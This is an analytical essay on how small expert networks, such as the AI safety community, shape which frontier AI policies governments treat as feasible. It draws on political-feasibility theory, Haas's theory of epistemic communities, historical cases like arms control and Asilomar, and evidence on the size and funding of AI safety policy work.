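# How small expert networks shape which frontier AI policies seem feasible

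## What does it mean for experts to decide which AI policies seem feasible?

Frontier AI policy consists of the measures that governments take, or consider taking, towards the most capable general-purpose AI models. By 2024 it had become fairly ordinary to require developers to tell the authorities about any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. President Biden had imposed such a duty in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the European Union had written a compute trigger into its AI Act. Most commentators, however, regarded a halt to frontier training as unrealistic. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported on an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, urged laboratories to stop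 training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, for at least six months.

People who ruled out the halt gave different reasons. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, thought the letter's scenarios had little to do with real language models, and said in TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* that a debate about making AI stop was "neither helpful nor realistic". Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, told TUM (2023) that nobody could enforce a global moratorium. According to Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, the US government lacked both the staff and the technical means to verify compliance. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed with the call for regulation but not the call for a moratorium, Fortune (2023)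 reported. Even Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute behind the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies.

So a think-tank analyst, an academic, a company head and a campaigner all doubted that a halt would happen, but only some of them said that it could not. How much do such people shape what governments regard as possible, and does a fairly small, closely linked group of them have most of that influence? These questions are as much about expertise and power as about AI.

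### Options and option sets

A policy option is a specific measure that a government could adopt, such as a reporting duty, a licence, an export control or a pause. The option set is the smaller group of measures that officials seriously consider at a given time. Specialists can discuss far more options than officials consider. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists proposals for temporary and permanent pauses, licensing regimes, controls on the inputs to AI, international research hubs and new treaties, and its compiler estimates that it covers at most about 70% of the work in the field. An official may therefore never consider a pause even though specialists have written about it.

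Besides a pause, the 2023 letter called for new regulatory authorities, watermarks on AI output, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research, according to TechTarget. When a reporter asked the White House about the letter, the press secretary pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding guide from the year before, and to work already under way.

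"Frontier AI" refers both to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and to the policy category that officials have built around them. Companies helped create that category. In September 2023, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* noted that OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used the term to separate the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues object that the international meetings that autumn focused on unforeseen capabilities and pre-release tests and neglected the prior question of who controls the production of these systems and who sets the agenda for them. The choice of category affects which policies come to mind. Officials who start from "frontier AI" readily think of testing models before release, while those who start from automated decisions about people think of rules for software that ranks job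 applicants, which the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

### Three kinds of feasibility

A measure is technically feasible if the tools to carry it out exist. It is administratively feasible if some agency has the staff, legal powers and information to run it. Political feasibility is harder to define. In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) complained that people used the phrase far more loosely than "technical feasibility" or "economic feasibility".

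Majone's remedy was to start from constraints. *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy* (Skodvin, 2007) quotes him defining a constraint as any feature of the environment that can affect a policy's results and that the policy maker does not control. A proposal is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints on the problem. The political constraints are limits on political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, and limits that come from the institutional framework. Majone wanted analysts who call a policy "politically infeasible" to name the particular constraint it fails to satisfy. He also warned against confusing feasibility with political cost or political opportunity, since a measure may hurt its backers politically, or be badly timed, and still be feasible.

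This rule supports some verdicts on the halt better than others. Omaar named no constraint. She thought the idea mistaken, which is a judgement about desirability. Pichai spoke for a firm that would have had to stop work, so his reservation points to a limit on distribution. Gasser and Brookings raised the most specific objections, which were administrative. Brookings expected a moratorium to rely on self-reporting, with companies and universities certifying that they were not doing forbidden work, and thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. A reporting duty also depends on developers to come forward, so it has the same weakness to a lesser degree. A firm has far more to gain by hiding a forbidden training run than by hiding one that it only has to declare.

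In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) start from the idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They propose a categorical test, which gives a yes-or-no answer, and a comparative test, which ranks outcomes as more or less feasible. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) restates their account and connects the categorical test with hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature. The comparative test also includes soft constraints: economic, institutional and cultural circumstances, and other people's motivation. People can overcome soft constraints, so an outcome that ranks low today may rank higher later.

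A halt to frontier training breaks no law of nature, so it passes the categorical test. The dispute is about where it falls on the comparative scale, although words like "impossible" suggest that it fails the categorical test. Feasibility also depends on who is acting. In Silva's example, a small group of American volunteers cannot reform health care, but Congress and the president can, by passing a bill and signing it. Members who vote against their constituents' wishes may lose their seats, but for Silva that risk does not affect what they are able to do. By the same reasoning, the Future of Life Institute could not have halted training itself, but it is much less clear that a government could not have.

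The philosopher David Wiens doubts the distinction between hard and soft constraints. He argues that any society has limited money, institutions and motivation, and that whatever it uses for one reform is unavailable for others. Silva replies that one should first assess each outcome alone, then ask which combinations are compatible. The reply seems right as a matter of definition, but a legislature with only a few free weeks in its calendar still faces Wiens's problem, because an AI bill takes time from some other bill.

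### Feasibility as a forecast

If other people's motives count among the constraints, a judgement of political feasibility is partly a forecast of what those people will accept. Skodvin quotes a definition that makes the forecast explicit: political feasibility is the relative likelihood that a government could adopt and implement a proposal in a way that solves or eases the problem. As early as 1969, *The prediction of political feasibility* suggested a method for making such forecasts.

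In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin judges which AI policies could pass after the US elections of November 2026. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation with roots in effective altruism. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that getting the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a presidential veto would be pretty hard. He therefore recommends starting with measures that both parties already like, including tighter export controls on China and a duty on companies to protect their models from theft. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it comes from an advocate speaking for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on what to work on.

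Expert forecasts about whether a policy is feasible can help make themselves true. Suppose that 60 senators would support a licensing bill, but each will work for it only if she expects the other 59 to do the same. A trusted adviser tells them that the bill has 40 votes, so they do nothing and it fails. If the adviser had said 60, the bill would have passed, and that forecast would have looked accurate too.

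The effect also works more slowly, by preventing preparation. When staff expect a measure to fail, they do not draft it, and nobody estimates its cost or develops the inspection methods it would need. If an emergency later makes the measure attractive, no detailed proposal is ready. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (November 2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford criticised some people in the AI safety community for having given up hope of a policy solution, which they called defeatist and premature.

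Experts' predictions have a limited effect on what is feasible. Their confidence does not give an agency the means to detect a hidden training run, though their pessimism may well stop anyone from funding the research that would. Some constraints also exist regardless of what experts predict. In May 2026 the White House pulled a draft order on frontier models after President Trump reportedly objected that it would hinder American firms competing with Chinese models. The draft reportedly asked developers to share models with the government up to 90 days before release, and the version he signed in June cut this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). An adviser who had predicted in April that the 90-day period would not survive would have been right, but the prediction would not have caused the change.

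### Agenda control and the Overton window

People can also shape which options are considered without winning any open argument. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that studies of who wins visible decisions overlook a second form of power, the power to keep issues off the agenda. In a passage that the textbook SLCC Pressbooks reproduces, they describe a person, A, who creates or reinforces values and institutional practices to limit public debate to matters "comparatively innocuous to A". An example in AI policy would be a consultation in which officials assumed that training would continue and asked only which tests to run. The idea is hard to apply, however. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz failed to distinguish covert control from a general bias in the system. When an option is missing from the record, the gap doesn't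 show whether an adviser quietly removed it or nobody thought of it.

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme to the public. It is named after Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst who thought that politicians mostly work within the window and that advocates do better by moving it. The pause letter may have moved it. Six months after the letter was published, Axios judged that it had lost the immediate battle but had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". This is a journalist's inference from the order of events, and the sudden popularity of chatbots could account for much of the change. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had damaged their credibility with developers. The window also differs from the option set, since voters may find a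 measure respectable that no official is working on, and few of them may have heard of one that officials are working hard on.

### The groups involved

The AI safety community consists of researchers and policy specialists concerned chiefly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Much of its funding and staff has come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruism is broader than AI safety. According to an AFP report in The Standard, two of the movement's three big causes are global poverty and factory-farmed animals, and much of its interest in AI came from rationalism, a neighbouring online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk belong to neither group.

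The AI ethics community focuses mainly on bias, labour, surveillance and other present harms. It has often opposed the safety community over what to emphasise. Axios observed that the pause letter split AI's critics, and one camp accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do.

National-security technology specialists come from defence, intelligence, cybersecurity and export control, and treat AI as a strategic asset and a possible weapon. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, gives them a leading role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the National Security Agency first among the bodies the order requires to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models.

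Policy staff at AI developers help write frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which a firm links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. They also deal with governments over voluntary arrangements. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the US standards institute, access to major new models before and after release.

Investors and officials who favour fast development argue that delay sacrifices growth or gives China an advantage. Trump's objection to the 90-day review is an example of this argument, and Wiblin describes him as strongly opposed to any binding AI regulation.

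Membership overlaps a good deal. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading developer, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for slower gains in capability. He says he is not part of effective altruism, but his former roommate Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, one of the movement's early organisations. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 and signed the pause letter in 2023.

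### Three claims and their evidence

Peter Haas used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of recognised experts with shared beliefs and a policy project. His *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject argued that such networks can shape how states understand their own interests. Applied to frontier AI, this idea becomes three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

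| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A small number of linked people and organisations supply much of the advice | Counts of authors, advisers, funders and employers, with another policy field for comparison |
| Influence | Officials acted differently because of that advice | Drafts, testimony or wording that lead from experts to a decision, and grounds for thinking that officials would otherwise have chosen differently |
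| Narrowing | Officials considered fewer options than they would have with other advisers | A list of available options, a record of when each dropped out, and reasons to blame the advice and not a veto, a budget or a lobby |

Policymakers can ignore a concentrated network. After the pause letter, TechTarget found that lawmakers and the White House had generally not acknowledged it. Influence can also widen the options, since an adviser who brings officials a workable compute trigger gives them a measure they lacked. And a large, varied group of advisers can still narrow the options if they all share one assumption. It is hardest to show that advisers narrowed the options, because that requires a comparison with advice nobody gave.

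### Timeline, 2022 to late 2026

- **October 2022:** The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its compute-based reporting duty.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts an international summit on frontier AI safety.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force.
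- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier models and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, stops short of licensing.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for slower capability gains.
- **November 2026:** California unveils proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, Hashim and colleagues report.
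- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones; Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

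## What does the theory of epistemic communities say, and how has it fared elsewhere?

The sociologist Burkart Holzner wrote of an "epistemic community" in 1968, and in 1975 the international relations scholar John Ruggie used the term for people who share a whole way of looking at social reality. Peter Haas defined it more concretely in his 1992 *Introduction*, as a particular set of people, usually fairly small, whom a researcher could list by name. According to Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, most scholars have since kept closely to Haas's version and applied it mainly in single case studies of scientists and economists.

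Haas was trying to explain a change in what governments do. Around 1950 the world had 70 independent countries with a total of about 850 ministries. By 1975 it had 140 countries and 2,500 ministries, and between 1972 and 1982 the governments of 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. Ministers now had to make rules about subjects as different as the ozone layer, exchange rates and fish stocks, and few knew much about all of them. Many theories of international relations assumed that each state already knew its interests and how to pursue them. Haas doubted this and asked who tells a state what its interests are when it faces a problem it doesn't understand.

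### Haas's four tests

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members must also have four things in common. One of his own cases, the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer, makes them easier to picture:

- They share values that give them a reason to act, such as a duty to protect people from a danger that nobody can see.
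- They share causal beliefs, which connect actions to results. If chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, then making less of them protects it.
- They share standards of validity, meaning that they agree among themselves on what counts as good evidence and how to weigh it.
- They share a policy project, a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off.

Each of these tests rules out some groups. Economists share training and methods but not goals, so Haas calls them a profession rather than an epistemic community, though a subgroup such as the Keynesians could qualify. Bureaucracies fail because they work largely to protect their missions and budgets. Members of an interest group may share goals without sharing beliefs about cause and effect. Haas suggests that interest groups can also be distinguished by how they respond to evidence, because members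 of an epistemic community withdraw from the policy debate when evidence undermines their causal beliefs, while interest groups carry on. In a study of whaling published with Haas's article, M. J. Peterson used these distinctions to separate the whale scientists from the industry's managers and from environmental campaigners.

The withdrawal test is good in principle, but researchers can seldom use it because few groups face a clear refutation. Haas offers one piece of evidence that some experts would pass. Atmospheric scientists who worked for corporations stuck to their findings about ozone even though they conflicted with their employers' immediate economic needs.

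Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists or come from one discipline, and they can work inside government. Cross cites William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis's study of trade negotiations, in which the community included journalists, officials, lawyers, academics and industry specialists.

### How advice turns into policy

The process starts with uncertainty. Haas, following the political scientist Alexander George, says officials are uncertain when they lack either adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge needed to judge where each course of action leads. They need someone to explain how a physical or social process works, and raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions will not help them much. Haas thought it often took a crisis to make officials ask for this help, since organisations tend to stick to their habits, though experts can produce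 the shock themselves by publishing an alarming result.

Political scientists disagree about what happens when officials ask experts for advice. Organisation theorists expect officials to defer to whoever gives credible technical advice. Others expect leaders to accept only the advice that helps them do what they already wanted. Haas accepted that leaders sometimes consult experts just to justify a decision, to have someone to blame if it goes wrong, or to gather statistics as an excuse for waiting. But he thought this was less likely under real uncertainty, because a leader who does not understand a problem may not know which policy serves her or who her allies are. He also thought that experts consulted for these reasons sometimes push policy towards their own goals.

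The experts then interpret the problem by explaining what causes what, how one issue affects another, and who stands to gain or lose. Their explanations can change what a government thinks its interests are. For example, a government whose firms export chlorofluorocarbons has an obvious interest in exporting more, until scientists explain that the chemicals will raise the rate of skin cancer among its own citizens.

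Their interpretation also limits the alternatives, and this step matters most to the claim that expert networks narrow the options. In the *Introduction* Haas writes that experts can shorten the list of options by identifying those that their causal understanding rules out. He connects this with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which organisations search until they find an option that is good enough instead of comparing every possible one. If officials will look at only four options, the person who picks the four has a lot of power, even though the officials still choose among them. But in the same passage Haas says that experts also introduce alternatives, so his theory doesn't predict that advice will narrow the option set.

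Finally, members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where they can write their assumptions into procedures that outlast the original crisis. To show how an early decision can persist, Haas cites the Norwegian oil ministry, which in the 1970s regulated safety on offshore rigs with the rules it had earlier applied to oil tankers. He expected a community with members in such posts to keep its influence until a later crisis cast doubt on its advice.

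### Pollution in the Mediterranean

Haas had worked out much of this in an earlier study of the Mediterranean. In 1975 the states around the sea adopted an action plan against pollution, developed by the United Nations Environment Programme. Complying cost much more than signing, since cleaner water meant treating sewage and restraining industry. In *Do regimes matter?*, Haas (1989) asked why governments complied anyway.

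He concluded that the plan had given power to a group of experts, who then persuaded their own governments to adopt new objectives. They worked as a coalition across borders, and national policies converged. The case follows the steps of the theory fairly closely. Governments knew little about which pollutants were in the water or where they came from. Ecologists and marine scientists measured them and persuaded officials to look beyond the visible oil from ships to the sewage and industrial waste that rivers and cities discharged. Some of these scientists gained authority in national environment agencies. Algeria had at first suspected that pollution control would hold back its industry, but it later supported the plan.

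The order of events fits the theory a little awkwardly, though. Governments had agreed to cooperate before the experts gained much of their power, and the agreement helped the experts gain it. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later convergence would have come without the experts, since some political willingness already existed.

Scholars also disagree about whether the plan worked. Kütting's *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* uses it to argue that researchers who study such agreements measure political benefit and neglect environmental benefit. In her view, policy makers aim for measures that their institutions can carry out, without checking whether those measures are enough to protect the sea. Frantzi's *International environmental regime effectiveness* also calls the plan's effectiveness ambiguous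 and dependent on one's viewpoint. None of this refutes Haas, who says he is studying the political influence of experts and not whether their advice is correct. But it does raise a problem for anyone who measures success by influence, because a network could persuade every ministry on the coast to adopt a feasible programme that was much too small.

### Arms control: experts who added an option

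In the late 1950s the public argument over nuclear weapons was mostly between people who wanted more of them and people who wanted to abolish them. A fairly small circle of American strategists and scientists argued instead that two enemies could keep their weapons and still cooperate to make war less likely. They thought the danger lay in anything that tempted either side to strike first, and that missile defences could do this. If one side believed it could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike, it might think striking first was worth the risk. Its rival, fearing this, would build more missiles or fire earlier.

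In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that this group played a key part in creating the shared international understanding of arms control. Nobody had experienced a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations about one depended on abstract models and causal theories, which the strategists supplied. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed the strategists' argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors per site.

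This case best supports the view that experts widen the set of options. Without the strategists, officials would probably not have thought of a treaty that deliberately left both countries exposed to attack. I would not call it pure widening, however, because the strategists assumed that both sides would keep their weapons. In 1961 the American and Soviet governments had formally agreed on principles for complete disarmament, but by the end of the decade they were negotiating about how to manage their arsenals. The strategists probably contributed to that change, although both governments had plenty of their own reasons to give up on disarmament.

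Protest movements also put options on the agenda, and a history of strategists alone would miss their influence. Protesters against radioactive fallout did much to make a halt to nuclear tests a serious proposal when President Eisenhower preferred his own ideas. In the 1980s, the campaign for a nuclear freeze pushed the Reagan administration into talks earlier than it had planned.

Later efforts show that such influence has limits. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines American and Russian nuclear cooperation programmes in the 1990s that a similar network of scientists and strategists supported. It notes that many of the programmes looked promising but eventually faltered, and that observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

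Trade in services resembles the early arms control case. According to Cross's summary of Drake and Nicolaïdis, governments did not at first describe banking or telecommunications as trade, and they thought it risky to open these industries to foreign firms. Specialists persuaded them that services belonged in the world trade talks that began in 1986. Once governments accepted the idea, the specialists lost influence because officials no longer needed them to explain it.

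### Climate scenarios and carbon removal

Climate modellers seem to have added one policy option and crowded out others with the same work. When governments settled on limiting warming to 2°C, modellers used integrated assessment models to find out how it could happen. These computer models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and look for the cheapest way to meet a given goal. Many of the resulting scenarios let emissions overshoot and then removed carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, usually by growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Hardly anybody was doing this when the modellers put it into their scenarios, and nobody at anything like the scale they assumed.

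In *Duality in climate science* (2015), the climate scientist Kevin Anderson counted 400 scenarios that gave at least an even chance of staying below 2°C. Of these, 344 (86%) assumed that large-scale carbon removal would succeed. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, which was already in the past.

Part of the reason is that these models usually discount future costs, often by about 5% a year. At that rate, spending $100 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in fifty years counts as less than $9 today. A model that minimises total cost will therefore delay many expensive emissions cuts and rely on later removal, unless the modeller forbids it. This happens even if no modeller favours carbon removal, because most of them use similar models with similar discount rates.

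In *The politics of anticipation* (2018), Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study how climate science and politics interact, argued that such pathways can help create the future they describe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, presents its scenarios as information, not recommendations. But a reader who sees carbon removal in nearly every pathway to 2°C may conclude that it is a normal part of climate policy and that planning for it is realistic. Options that the models seldom explored, such as deliberately reducing energy demand, don't gain the same credibility.

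The people who assess this research form a fairly narrow group. *Narrowing the Climate Field*, by Hannah Hughes and Matthew Paterson (2017), found that many of the people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation had trained at a few institutions, mainly American and British, and had often published together. This is evidence of concentration, but it doesn't show that different authors would have produced different scenarios.

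In the modellers' defence, governments chose the temperature goal, and the modellers told them that by then it was very hard to meet without carbon removal. If that was true, they were reporting a constraint. Anderson's 56 remaining scenarios support this defence, because they required emissions to peak in 2010, which was no longer possible. I object to how easily "hard to meet without removal" turned into an assumption that removal would be available. The field did respond to its critics. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming prominently featured a pathway with low energy demand and no capture of carbon from burning crops. So the options did narrow for some years, but the narrowing was reversible, at least on paper.

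### Asilomar, 1975

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists in the field, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume the experiments.

The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. That left the question of how to stop a dangerous organism from escaping, and the biologists had good answers to it. They proposed matching each laboratory's precautions to the estimated risk of the experiment, and using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

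The organisers decided the meeting's scope in advance, so it was unlikely to recommend a public licensing body or a ban on military research. Because we know why those options were left out, the meeting is clearer evidence of narrowing than most cases. But its narrow scope did not limit debate elsewhere for long. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA work at Harvard and temporarily halted the riskier experiments. Congress considered several bills the next year but passed none.

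The scientists' defenders can say that the meeting lasted only a few days, that a wider agenda might have produced no agreement, and that the laboratory hazards turned out to be smaller than feared. The biologists had also proposed a moratorium and kept to it without any government asking them to, and they then decided, mostly among themselves, when it should end.

### Objections and replies

#### Governments may have wanted it anyway

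James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, wrote a commentary published alongside Haas's article. Cross groups him with Claire Dunlop among critics who hold that experts cannot achieve much through knowledge alone. In their view, experts have to join political coalitions and bargain like everyone else, which makes it unclear whether the knowledge or the bargaining produced the result.

Suppose one country will accept pollution cuts of up to 30% and its neighbour insists on at least 40%, so they cannot agree. Scientists then show the first country that the pollution is ruining its own beaches, and it becomes willing to cut by 45%. Here the experts have changed what a state wants. But perhaps the country would have accepted 45% all along, and the scientists only helped the two sides settle on a number. The treaty and most of the documents would be the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell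 which one happened.

Hindsight makes this worse. Experts propose many policies and governments adopt the few they can tolerate, so a researcher who works backwards from an adopted policy will nearly always find an expert who recommended it.

Haas answers with a research method he calls straightforward but painstaking. The researcher lists the community's members, establishes what they believed from their early publications and testimony, and traces what they did. She then identifies credible alternatives that the community's influence ruled out, and considers other explanations for officials' decisions. She should also compare countries where the community was active with those where it was not, and policy before and after it arrived. This is a reasonable reply, but few scholars have done all of it. The single case studies that Cross found dominating the field usually lack the comparison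 needed to answer Sebenius.

#### Experts may matter only on small questions

Ronald Krebs accepts that experts may dominate decisions on matters such as the effects of a pollutant, but doubts that heads of state rely on them for basic questions of foreign policy. Haas partly agrees, and reports that earlier studies of scientists in American policy and regulation found they had at best slight and passing influence. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, which Haas included as a limiting case, found that experts could agree only on matters fairly removed from political conflict. Haas also says that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments act on experts' preferences.

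Cross replies that experts often work inside government, where they already have access, and that governments sometimes create the community themselves. For instance, the American government initially selected the arms control experts whom Adler studied. This answers the concern that experts are outsiders seeking access, but it doesn't show that leaders listen to the experts on their staff. It also brings back Sebenius's difficulty, because a government that picks its advisers can pick people who already agree with it.

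In *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, Haas wrote that comparative research in the 1990s had found a powerful role for epistemic communities in several fields beyond the environment. He was judging a research programme that he helped to found.

#### How much do members have to agree?

Cross treats the cohesion of an epistemic community as a matter of degree and expects more cohesive communities to have more influence, whereas early work treated a community as either existing or not. She proposes four measures of cohesion, not all of which have to be strong: how competitively members are selected and trained, how often and how informally they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture.

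Cross takes her examples from the European Union. When national governments give senior military officials firm instructions that conflict with an existing consensus among their colleagues, the officials often stay away and send deputies to read the instructions out. This is better evidence of cohesion than of influence, and Cross presents the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for others to test.

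The arms control case, by contrast, suggests that members of an expert community may only need to agree on what they oppose, or on how to frame the question. Adler describes the arms control community, one of the most successful, as several factions that shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the field's founding books in 1961, later campaigned for missile defences and against the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty. A researcher who finds experts quarrelling in public therefore cannot conclude that they have no common assumptions.

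Cross would also loosen the theory by treating uncertainty as the normal state of world politics, rather than the aftermath of a crisis, and by counting diplomats, judges and military officers as possible members. I think she is right that Haas never limited the idea to scientists. But if uncertainty is everywhere and most kinds of professionals qualify, almost any policy could be attributed to some epistemic community, which makes the theory much harder to disprove.

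#### Experts have interests and backgrounds too

Krebs also asks whether members of an epistemic community might simply be pursuing their careers or repeating the assumptions of their national culture. Other critics go further and argue that funders and career prospects decide which research questions look fruitful. Haas accepts that social conditioning affects all technical advice to some degree, but replies that its effects vary by discipline and that open argument among specialists can reduce the distortion over time. He considers the experts' claim to special knowledge suspect but not hopelessly flawed.

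This reply is less convincing when specialists share funders and training, or when they can't check their beliefs against results. The strategists who modelled nuclear war, for example, couldn't check theirs because such a war had never happened.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, raises a different problem. She argues that science and political order shape each other, which she and others call co-production. Haas tends to describe knowledge flowing one way, from experts to the officials who need it. Jasanoff would point out that political institutions have already influenced which questions the experts study and what counts as an acceptable answer. The climate scenarios fit her description well. Governments chose a temperature goal, modellers built pathways to it, and the pathways then affected what governments thought the goal required, so neither group can be credited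 or blamed as the first mover.

Haas's own references contain evidence for Jasanoff's view. The *Introduction* cites studies in which states reacted differently to the same expert evidence, as American and British regulators did over the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, and Canadian and American regulators did over the weedkiller alachlor. These cases suggest that a consensus among specialists is not enough to settle policy. Haas concludes that experts also need bureaucratic power. Jasanoff's deeper explanation is that countries differ in how they decide what counts as proof.

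### When the theory expects influence

By 2013 researchers had identified a fair number of conditions under which experts seem to be persuasive. Cross lists them, building on a review by Anthony Zito. The table condenses her list and adds Haas's point about state power.

| Condition | Influence is more likely when | Example or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The issue is new or complex, or officials are unhappy with past policy | Nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers |
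| Access | Experts can reach all the necessary top officials, or hold posts themselves | The US government initially chose the arms control experts |
| Timing | They arrive while people are still settling the terms of the debate and the costs of change are unknown | Specialists defined services as trade before the talks began |
| Type of question | The matter is technical, has respected numerical data and concerns natural systems more than social ones | Marine pollution fits much better than nuclear strategy |
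| Competition | Rival networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims | Conflicting evidence from other experts raises the barrier |
| Fit | Their goals suit the norms of existing institutions | Officials want solutions that do not disrupt too much |
| Power | Strong states and high politics do not stand in the way | Joint US-Russian programmes faltered after the Cold War |

Scholars disagree about some of the rows. Haas gives crises a large role, while Cross thinks a crisis makes officials more likely to consult experts but doesn't make the experts more likely to succeed. The arms control case also fits poorly with the row on the type of question, because the strategists had little hard data and dealt with the behaviour of governments, yet still helped to produce a major treaty.

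These are all conditions for influence, and influence can also end a policy altogether. Haas mentions attempts to agree on international commodity arrangements, which collapsed after specialists agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Influence should be expected to narrow the options only under some further condition, such as officials who stop searching early, or a shared model or agenda that leaves out some options before anyone has examined them. The climate scenarios and Asilomar had this feature. Arms control had it to a lesser degree, for those who still wanted disarmament.

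The condition about fit makes the list harder to use as a test. If experts succeed most often when their goals suit the institutions they advise, their apparent successes will mostly be cases where governments needed the least persuading, and where Sebenius's objection is hardest to answer. Cases where experts got something that officials, such as Kosygin in 1967, initially resisted are stronger evidence of expert influence.

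## How concentrated are the expert networks around frontier AI?

Haas's method for studying an expert community starts with a list of its members. The closest thing to such a list for frontier AI is a rough count of organisations from September 2025. By that count, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

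The count of 500 leaves out some Chinese institutes and professors who study AI safety in ordinary computer science departments, but it includes people at broad research centres who spend only part of their time on the subject. About 85 of the 500 work for government bodies such as the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute, and about 30 work for the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are closer to the AI ethics community. So the specialists outside government who work on catastrophic risk and policy may number only a few hundred.

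Concentration depends on how those few hundred people are connected. If they had fifty unrelated employers and fifty unrelated funders, a minister who consulted ten of them would probably hear several different views. The available evidence covers four kinds of connection: money, careers, co-authored papers and the sources that officials cite.

### Money and careers

US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most organisations in the field therefore rely on private donors who worry about advanced AI, and those donors very often have strong ties to effective altruism, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and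 individual researchers working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, the online AI publication that criticised the field's insularity in that article.

Calculating what share of funding the $205 million represents would require the total that all donors, governments and companies spend on the same work. Because the figure includes technical research as well as policy, it also can't be used to determine who pays for the advice that ministers receive.

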